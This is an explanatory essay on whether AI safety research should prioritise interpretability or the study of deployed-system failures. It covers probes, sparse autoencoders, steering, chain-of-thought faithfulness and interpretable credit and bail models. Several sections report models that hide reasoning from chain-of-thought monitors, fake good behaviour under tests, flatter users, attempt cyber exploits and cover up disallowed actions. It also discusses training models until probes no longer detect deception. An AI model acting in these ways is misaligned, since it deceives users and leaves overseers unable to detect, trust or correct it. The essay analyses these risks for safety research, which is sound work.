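# Should AI safety research put interpretability ahead of studying how deployed systems fail?

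## What it means to look inside a model, and what it means to study its failures

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers work on interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Others study failures by collecting cases in which systems went wrong, provoking new ones in tests, and monitoring systems in use. Both kinds of work need money, skilled people and access to models, all of which are scarce. Some researchers hold that nobody can make AI safe without first seeing how a model reaches its outputs. Others think they can learn more from a good record of real failures, properly explained. A fair part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, so the terms need some care.

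### Trained, not programmed

Interpretability research is needed because people don't write AI models the way they write other software. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a simplified autopilot in which one rule raises the nose whenever it sinks and another corrects a bank to the left with a slight roll to the right. After a mishap, an engineer can find the rule that fired. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains no rules of that sort. Developers train it by running text through a network with a huge set of adjustable numbers, which an algorithm shifts slightly whenever the network's predictions miss. No person wrote down the method the network ends up using to answer a question. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it did not understand how models do most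 of what they do.

A model's adjustable numbers are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that the British government commissioned, describes a network as layers of simple processing units, with a weight for the strength of each connection between them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. All users of a model share the same weights, but each input produces new activations.

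Rudner and Toner imagine a small model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. It multiplies age by one number and schooling by another, then adds the results. The two multipliers are the weights. For a forty-year-old with sixteen years of schooling, the two intermediate products correspond to activations. Anybody can understand this model because each weight applies to one named thing. In a deep network, a weight connects one unnamed unit to another, and there may be billions of weights. Rudner and Toner therefore think "black box" is not quite the right phrase, since people can see the numbers but lack a way to get from them to the concepts they care about.

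Only whoever holds a model can see its weights and activations. Many companies let outsiders reach their models only through an online service, which limits them to black-box methods. These use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. White-box methods read or change the weights or activations.

### A refused loan, and three things called "glass box"

People use "glass box", the opposite of a black box, to mean three quite different things. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications and turns down a woman, who asks why. In the United States, the bank must give her the principal reasons. The kind of model it used greatly affects what it can truthfully tell her.

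The bank may have used a glass-box model in the strict sense, one built so that people could follow how it reaches each output. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes one made for a public challenge from FICO, the credit-scoring company. It sorts 23 facts about an applicant into ten groups, such as late payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. Each fact adds or subtracts points depending on the range it falls in. For instance, an external risk rating of 63 or below adds 1.799 points towards default, and a rating above 80 subtracts 1.094. The points in each group give an estimate of the chance of default, and a weighted sum of the ten estimates, converted to a value between 0 and 1, gives the final estimate. For one sample applicant the model put the risk at 95.2%, and the largest contributions came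 from delinquency (1.973 points) and the age of accounts (1.947). If the refused woman had that record, the bank could cite late payments and a short credit history, and she could check the calculation by hand.

Chen and colleagues found their model no less accurate than the other common machine-learning models they tried. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a more general argument by Cynthia Rudin, one of the team, that in high-stakes settings a readable model usually loses little accuracy. The credit data made the task easier in one respect, because all 23 inputs had a plain meaning before training, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

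A bank with an opaque scoring model can still give a rejected applicant reasons by using a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One such method fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour, and another looks for a change that would have reversed the decision. These explanations depend on choices the applicant isn't told about. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports a case in which the leading reason for refusal changed when the analysis compared the same applicant, scored by the same model, with a different set of successful applicants.

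Researchers have not agreed on a single test of whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful, meaning true to what the model did. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To see how tests might disagree, suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with late payments or heavy card debt. One applicant has both, and the bank cites only her late payments. If her file showed only the late payments, the model would still refuse her, so the stated reason passes a test of sufficiency. If the late payments were removed instead, the model would still refuse her because of the card debt, so the same reason fails a test of comprehensiveness.

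Or the bank may have given her file to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text, the chain of thought, is the second thing people call a glass box. She would get a readable paragraph about, say, her debt-to-income ratio, but that ratio might not have decided the matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models on synthetic loan applications, changing one detail at a time. One of the seven, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file gave them a minority religion rather than a majority one. Among the responses where that detail changed the decision, only 12.4% cited religion as a factor. In one pair of responses, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and tolerable in the other.

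A chain of thought is another of the model's outputs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that reading it makes no direct use of the model's internals. The chain of thought may be informative, but it may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When Anthropic traced the computation, it found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

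That tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to identify a trained network's internal parts and what they compute. Here "glass box" means an opaque model that researchers examine with tools, which don't make the model itself any simpler. The most common tools are probes, sparse autoencoders and steering.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. They run many inputs through the model, label each one (this is a request for help with a cyberattack, this is not), and fit the classifier to the activations. In the simplest version the probe's score is

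$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at the $j$-th of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and $w$ is the list of numbers the probe has learned. A score above some threshold counts as a detection. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the check costs next to nothing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put it at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check each request, and Google now runs such probes in the version of Gemini that the public uses. Someone has to think of the property first, though, and supply the labels. And a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, which doesn't mean that the model uses it.

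A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features, each meant to stand for one concept. The reason for rewriting them, as Sharkey and colleagues explain it, is that a single unit in the original network often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE encodes the activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. In a common version, training minimises

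$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

so that the copy stays close to the original while nearly all the features stay at zero. Researchers then look at which inputs switch a feature on and give it a name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found millions of features, one of them for the Golden Gate Bridge. The copy does lose something. When researchers put an SAE's reconstruction, with 16 million features, in place of GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

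Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration, Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature until the model's replies began to centre on the bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the scientific use of steering as testing whether a feature causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. Anthropic ran a similar test on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Swapping the internal "Texas" features for "California" ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

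*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer tools in which a second language model turns activations into ordinary sentences.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tried these methods on mortgage decisions by Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except for a name that Americans tend to associate with white or with Black people. The approval rates were 27.27% and 27.13%, so the model's outputs looked fair. They then took the average difference in activations between the two groups, multiplied it by as much as 40, and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white-associated names. Doing this in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Adding differences between names associated with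 the same race had a much weaker effect. Using SAEs, they found no feature for race.

The model carries a signal about race that can change decisions when someone amplifies it. Nothing here shows that it changed the decision in the refused woman's case, and the near-equal approval rates suggest that it seldom changes anyone's. The finding is more useful to a regulator than to her, as a warning of a weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann then searched for instructions to the model that would expose the weakness, and one set that never mentioned race produced approval rates of 37.6% and 10.0%. But that search scored the instructions on the model's outputs and did not need the activations.

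### Incidents, tests and monitoring

Research on failures is just as varied. A model is distinct from the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as several models combined with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A failure can start in any of those parts, or in how people use the system.

An incident is an event in which an AI system in real use or live testing caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. Incident study means collecting, investigating and comparing incidents and near misses. In 2015, for example, users found that a Google image-recognition service often labelled Black people as gorillas. *EIS II*, an essay from a series on interpretability for engineers, points to a striking lack of Black people in the training data, which an investigator could notice without looking inside the model. For loan decisions, incident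 study would begin with complaints. An investigator would gather refusals that turned out to be wrong, look for what they had in common, and work back towards a cause.

Behavioural testing is running a model on chosen inputs and judging what it does. Testers can do this at any time, but most of the argument concerns tests before release, when a bad result can still stop a launch. The paired loan applications are tests of this kind, and no real applicant had to lose a loan for researchers to find the effect. These tests cover only the inputs that someone chooses. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose the factors to vary, and they acknowledge that a bias it never proposes will go untested. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently in use.

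Monitoring means watching a system in live use to catch problems as they happen. A bank might compare approval rates between groups every week and investigate when the gap widens. The probes in Gemini are an interpretability tool, but they are also a piece of failure research because they monitor for cyberattack requests.

The debate often treats these three activities as one, so an objection to one is taken as an objection to all. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are not enough, but this concerns behavioural testing and leaves open what a large collection of real complaints would have revealed. A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can make a test unreliable, but it cannot change the record of a harm that has already happened. Incident study, unlike testing, has to wait until something goes wrong or nearly does. Official advice distinguishes at least some of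 these activities. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists capability evaluations and incident reporting as separate items in its account of the safety report's recommendations.

### What "priority" can mean

Whether interpretability should have priority may be a question about where the next researcher or grant should go. The answer depends on how many people already work in each field and what one more would add. Someone could consider interpretability more important and still give the next grant to incident study if that field is short of people.

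The question may also be about which problem researchers must solve first because the others depend on it. They may need a stock of well-described failures to test interpretability tools on before they can build good ones, or they may need to understand the mechanisms behind failures before they can sort them sensibly. Neither view settles how much to spend on each task, since the one that comes first may need little money.

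Priority can also mean that nobody should release a system until researchers can explain how it reaches its outputs. This is the most demanding reading, and a sensible answer will vary with the stakes. A regulator could require a readable model for loans, accept an opaque one for film recommendations, and have no opinion about research grants. A researcher could, without contradiction, want the next grant to go to incident study and oppose the release of any much more capable system that nobody understands from the inside.

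The debate has three main positions. The first is that researchers must understand the inside of models first, because behaviour alone cannot show what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. The second is that they must study failures in use first, because real failures show which dangers matter and which remedies work. The third is close to the line in *EIS II* that "interpretability is a means to an end". It holds that interpretability deserves support to the extent that it helps people predict, explain or fix real failures better than other methods do.

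## The case for understanding the inside of models first

The best-known case for putting interpretability first is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in April 2025. Amodei points out that developers do not design what a model learns, so its faults can surprise them. He thinks the most dangerous faults, such as a tendency to deceive people, may not show in the model's behaviour. He also thinks models are gaining ability faster than researchers are learning to interpret them. He concludes that interpretability has to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

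### Grown, not built

Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. The grower picks the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but doesn't decide where each leaf grows. Few people in the debate deny that developers have just as little control over the mechanisms that training produces.

Amodei infers from this, more debatably, that people who don't know the mechanism behind a behaviour can't properly predict the behaviour or rule it out. One of his examples is the jailbreak, an input that tricks a model into giving help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers learn of a new jailbreak only when somebody finds one. He thinks they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically if they could see inside the model.

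But in a footnote he also lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as things people understand in principle, and sometimes control, without knowing them in detail. The same may be true of a model, in which case a full account of its parts would not be the only way to avoid being surprised by it.

### Faults that leave no outward sign

Much of the argument concerns deception. An arithmetic test will expose a model that is bad at arithmetic, but a model inclined to deceive its testers may pass their tests by deceiving them, so a good result is weak evidence that the model is honest. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He grants that the answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it.

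In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, gives a reason to expect the problem to get worse. People can still check today's models by reading a record of what the model did, correcting anything wrong, and checking again. That stops working once a model does things too complicated for its reviewers to follow. Hubinger sees no comparable reason why reading a model's internals must get harder. A more capable model can be better at faking good behavior during tests, but it isn't clear that it can be better at keeping the pretense out of its thoughts.

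This argument depends heavily on the phrase "isn't clear", and more capable models are often larger, which gives researchers more to interpret. Hubinger also acknowledges that the misbehaviour researchers had seen by then was easy to spot. The models' reasons for misbehaving appeared in their chains of thought, and testers could invent scenarios that brought the behaviour out, so the claim about hidden faults was mostly a forecast at that point.

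This argument has since gained some support. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results mean that testers who read what a model writes can see less of its thinking than before, though neither shows a model concealing a plan.

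In 2025 Amodei saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". That expectation has held up less well. Lindsey now mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. People could see at least some of this from outside, and Lindsey says it created a need for forensic investigation, which includes working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These cases don't show whether other faults remain hidden, because they include only the failures people noticed.

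### A race with dates

Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the powerful systems could arrive at least three years before the means to diagnose them. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

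Much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so the features found covered perhaps 3% of them. Researchers had also traced by hand a small number of circuits, the groups of features that carry out a step of the model's reasoning. Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Detecting most problems might not require a complete account of the model, though, and he stressed that partial progress is useful because each advance lets people diagnose a little more.

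Anthropic reported in October 2026 that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's capabilities and safety, include evidence from interpretability. This falls well short of showing that the tools catch most problems. The team behind the tools used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey says it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. His reasons are that outward signs have become weaker and there are more incidents to explain, and Amodei could accept both. But the change also means that the team best placed to pursue full understanding has decided not to wait for it before trying to help with safety work.

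Amodei's proposals are milder than his premises might suggest. He wants other companies, universities and independent researchers to put more people on interpretability. He wants governments to make companies disclose how they use it to test models before release, but he opposes requiring the tests for now because nobody can yet say what such a law should require. He also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. If those limits gave democracies a lead of a year or two, democracies could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems.

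Amodei wants more researchers to work on interpretability, and he strongly hopes that people will understand AI systems before those systems become very powerful. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, and he expects internal checks to become a key part of Anthropic's tests of its most capable models. He doesn't ask for a ban on releasing models that nobody understands.

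### A scan, and whether to train on it

Amodei compares mature interpretability to medical scanning. A doctor may use an MRI scan to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, then scan again to see whether the drug is working. Amodei wants a similar check-up for models that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would then retrain the model and repeat the scan.

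The comparison depends on the scan being independent of the treatment. In machine learning, developers keep a test set that they never train on, because a model's score on questions it has trained on is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Amodei thinks interpretability should serve as a test set for a model's values. Suppose a probe detects deceptive reasoning, and developers train the model until the probe no longer detects any. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the developers can no longer use the probe to find out which. Amodei therefore warns against training on the output of interpretability tools. He also warns against consulting them too often while adjusting one model's training, since each check lets the test influence the training a little.

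Others who want to look inside models first would do what he warns against. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to guide what models learn so that the models come to share human values. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hope to calculate how often a model would fail catastrophically and then train the model to lower that figure. A developer might train a model using some tools and keep others in reserve, but that works only if the reserved tools can detect what the model has learned to hide from the rest.

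### Repairs without a diagnosis

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users, and the fault became clear only when users reported it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Eric Ho, treats this as typical. It contrasts such failures with crashes in ordinary software, where a programmer can get a stack trace, which lists the steps the program was in the middle of, and can inspect the values it was using. Developers of a misbehaving model have no equivalent, so they retrain it on different data and see whether the behaviour goes away.

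Nobody knows how widely such a repair applies. If engineers retrain a flattering model until it gives frank answers about business plans and poems, they may have removed whatever produced the flattery, or they may have taught the model to be frank only on those subjects, so that it would still flatter someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. More tests would help if somebody thought of the right ones. Ho wants tools that trace a bad answer to particular parts of the model and to the training data behind it, and tools that compare a model before and after an update to show what changed, even when nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the new model was "off", and Ho thinks such tools might have helped them say specifically what was wrong.

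Ho is describing tools he hopes to have, and he says that success is not guaranteed. His company, Goodfire, also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reported in November 2026, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership. Ho's argument is also less opposed to studying failures than it may seem, because it starts from a failure that users reported and concerns what investigators should do next.

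### The case for public money

In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, asks the US government to fund some of this work. It compares Amodei's estimate of five to ten years with a forecast of human-level AI as early as 2027, and concludes that officials will have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that deploy them. The memo's argument is as much about adoption as about safety. It cites a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems that seem unreliable, and that Congress will not fund them.

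The federation wants the government to name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research, which would steer the budgets of agencies such as the National Science Foundation. The government could fund the work through grants, prizes or tax credits. The federation also wants federal laboratories to work with AI companies. Government security experts would attack a system to find weaknesses, and interpretability researchers would help repair them. Agencies that buy AI for high-stakes work would be asked to prefer the more interpretable system.

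The usual reason for public funding is that companies will not pay for research without a quick return, and the memo notes that the national plan exists partly to fill that gap. That reason applies only partly to interpretability. Amodei says Anthropic will try to turn it into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and Goodfire has built a company around it. Public funding is easier to justify for work that competitors would share, such as standard measures of how interpretable a system is. The purchasing proposal depends on such measures, because an agency can't favor the more interpretable of two systems unless it can rank them, which the memo acknowledges is currently hard. The memo also says that a strong safety strategy needs robust evaluations and control measures. The federation is therefore asking for more interpretability research without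 claiming that the other work can wait.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

None of this helps if people can't understand the inside of a large model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott raised that objection a month after Amodei's essay appeared, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). They class large networks with the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by following each molecule of air. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that a model's decisions are often like that, and they say it is an assumption that there is a process a person could understand.

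They also point to the size of advanced models, whose weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the weights about a billion times. If so short an account captured what the model does, they say, that might suggest a far smaller model could have done the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point about software that looks for pedestrians in images, saying that if simple rules could do it, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

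The objection matters most for safety in rare cases, because a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions. Suppose researchers find that a driving system detects pedestrians by looking for an upright body on two legs. That may be true of nearly every image they try, but it would tell them little about what the car will do when someone in a bulky costume crosses the road pushing a pram. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule works, and that risks often arise in those cases.

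They also point to a decade of disappointing tools, including sparse autoencoders. But they still support some work on a model's internals. They favour what they call representation engineering, which starts with patterns of activity across many units and works down to smaller parts only where that helps. They report using this approach, which includes steering, to make models more honest and harder to attack. They even adopt Amodei's comparison to an MRI scan, which shows blood flow and active regions of the brain without tracing a person's thoughts neuron by neuron.

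The objection about rare cases may also apply to the critics' own method. A steering direction for honesty often comes from averaging over many examples, and an average can omit an unusual case as easily as a circuit diagram can. The advantage the critics can fairly claim is that developers may be able to use the direction to change a model without first explaining everything it does.

### How good are the replies?

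Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers the complexity objection in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. Ho adds that biologists have to make do with imperfect measurements, while researchers who have a model can read every number in it and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

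The point about access is good. The point about design is hard to reconcile with Amodei's premise that nobody designed what a model learns. People did design the layers and the training procedure, but they want to understand what training produced. A model in use also isn't always a closed system. Once it can browse the web and run programs, its next action depends partly on what it finds there, which the weights don't contain.

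Individual neurons may also be easier to interpret than previously thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes the view, which Amodei's essay shares, that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, a language model. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable on its most generous measure.

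On this account, much apparent disorder is the result of ordinary development. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits of Qwen3-32B as preliminary. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak responses. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the findings hold, they are strong evidence against the suspicion that a network's parts have no meaning a person could recognise. They are weaker evidence against the argument from size, because even if each of a million neurons makes sense, together they don't give an account of the model that a person could grasp.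 And if rare behaviour depends on many weak responses acting together, the 90% may be less important than the remainder.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a theoretical reply in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, how well an explanation fits a model is a matter of fact. They also require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, so that an experiment on the model could prove it wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept all the definitions and still doubt that networks contain explanations researchers can extract, a view that Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call a hypothesis.

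An explanation of a model can be useful without reproducing everything the model does. Nobody will write a paragraph from which a reader could predict all of a large model's behavior, but answering a narrow question may take much less. To tell whether a thousand-digit number is even, one needs only the last digit. Whether a model is deceiving its user at this moment is also a narrow question. The answer may depend on a small, readable part of the activations or on a little of everything, and researchers will have to find out which by experiment, because the model's size doesn't settle it. Size is a more serious obstacle to guarantees. To show that a model will never do a certain thing on any input, an account has to cover the exceptions, and a short account leaves those out.

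ARC's plan tries to get round this by having a program do the calculation, so that nobody has to hold a terabyte in mind. Researchers would watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The program would combine that record with a description of the inputs the model is likely to receive, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. According to Winer, the researchers would not need an example of the failure, whereas testers have to wait for one to turn up in their samples. Winer calls the plan a "hoped-for pipeline", and several of its ingredients don't exist yet. It also needs a good description of future inputs, which will be hard to write when some of them come from attackers.

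### What each side would have to give up

Hendrycks and Hiscott can accept that developers grow models, that some faults stay hidden, and that capability is running ahead of understanding. But they deny that the mechanisms, once found, will add up to something people can use, a premise Amodei needs and mostly takes for granted. If they are right, he has to give up the idea that naming features and tracing circuits will eventually produce the scan, though he could still build it from coarser measurements. Anthropic's team has already moved some way in that direction, since Lindsey says its newer work describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction.

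If researchers used a full-size model's mechanisms to predict a rare and serious failure that nobody had yet seen, and the failure then occurred, Hendrycks and Hiscott would find it hard to maintain that explanations always leave out the cases that matter. They could still have doubts about the effort required, because a single success might have taken a large team many months.

Potts accepts most of Amodei's reasoning but doesn't put interpretability first. He thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer, and he credits the gains so far mostly to behavioural evaluations, adjustments to training and sound software design. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it fail. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests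 to break down as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. He shares Amodei's concern about hidden faults but expects it to take longer before testers can no longer find them.

Anyone who wants to put the study of real failures first permanently, not just for now, has to go further than Potts and believe that dangerous faults will usually show outward signs while there is still time to act. Someone who finds both sides too hopeful can reject the assumption that models will be opaque, since developers train opaque models by choice and could, at least for some purposes, build models that people can understand.

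## The case for models that are understandable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build understandable models instead of opaque ones wherever a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, lending and medicine. She helped to build the credit model that adds up points for late payments and short credit histories. She objects most to the usual alternative of keeping an opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation.

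Rudin defines a glass-box model differently for different kinds of data. For a table of facts about a person, she wants a short model, because people can handle only about seven things at once. Shortness means little when the data are the pixels of a photograph, so she looks for other ways to make the reasoning visible. She also calls a model a "black box" if it is simple enough to read but a company keeps it secret.

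### The trouble with a second model

Rudin's best-known argument is a dilemma. Suppose a bank has an opaque model and a simpler one that explains it. If the simpler model captured exactly what the opaque one computes, the bank could use the simpler model alone. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and Rudin says that nobody can then trust either the explanation or the model it is supposed to explain.

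The 90% figure matters less than it seems to, because the bank can run both models on any applicant and see whether they agree. But it can't see whether they agree for the same reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and ProPublica's model combined its inputs linearly, which COMPAS doesn't seem to do. ProPublica's model could therefore have relied on race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

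Other explanations give too little detail to be useful. A heat map, for instance, shows which parts of a picture a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Some explanations avoid the dilemma. A bank can tell a refused applicant that the model would have approved her with $1,000 less debt, and it can check this by running the model again. The statement is exactly true, but it can't replace the model because it covers only one applicant. Rudin replies that this isn't enough for serious decisions, where people often have to combine a score with information the model doesn't use. COMPAS, for example, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see this and allow for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the seriousness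 of the crime is left out.

The dilemma also applies less to researchers who trace a network's own computation, since they aren't fitting a separate imitation to its outputs. It still partly applies to sparse autoencoders, because their copy of a model's activations is imperfect too.

### Three rules and 130 questions

COMPAS is useful to Rudin in another way, because researchers can compare it with something much simpler. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which she co-wrote, describes an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises

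$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{the list misclassifies person } i] \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{number of rules})$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the data and $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. The researchers set $\lambda$ at 0.005, so a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point.

They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. A typical list predicts a new charge within two years for any man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new charge for everyone else. On people left out of the training data, such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions.

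COMPAS and the rule list are both wrong about one person in three. Both also wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, so a readable model can be just as unequal as a secret one. But the rule list makes a likely cause visible, because it uses age and prior offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. It does not use race, and when the researchers offered race as an input, the search did not select it. People can therefore argue about whether age and prior offences are fair grounds for a prediction, whereas with COMPAS they first had to argue about what the score used.

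A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

Some glass-box models give probabilities too. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) includes a score sheet for Kentucky that gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. The chance of reoffending within two years is then

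$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}-2)}}$$

Someone with four prior arrests scores 2, which gives a 50% chance. A fifth arrest raises the score to 3 and the chance to 73%. A judge can do the sum and see that the sheet uses only prior arrests.

Good models of this kind are hard to find, even though they look simple. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) reports tests on the records of 22,530 released prisoners. In one test, researchers rounded the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers, which left only one factor in the model. When comparing a prisoner who was later rearrested with one who wasn't, the rounded model ranked the rearrested prisoner as the higher risk 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An algorithm that searched directly for the best whole-number points reached 69.9% with five factors. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack the expertise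 for this kind of work, but she thinks money is the bigger obstacle, because a company can't easily charge for each use of a score that anyone can copy.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin has a statistical reason for expecting similar results elsewhere. It concerns what researchers call the Rashomon set, after a film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best one's:

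$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, h : L(h) \le L(h_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $L(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the data. When data is limited, many models often fit it about equally well. Rudin argues that if the set of such models is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple one. She points out that very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same data, as one would expect if the set were large.

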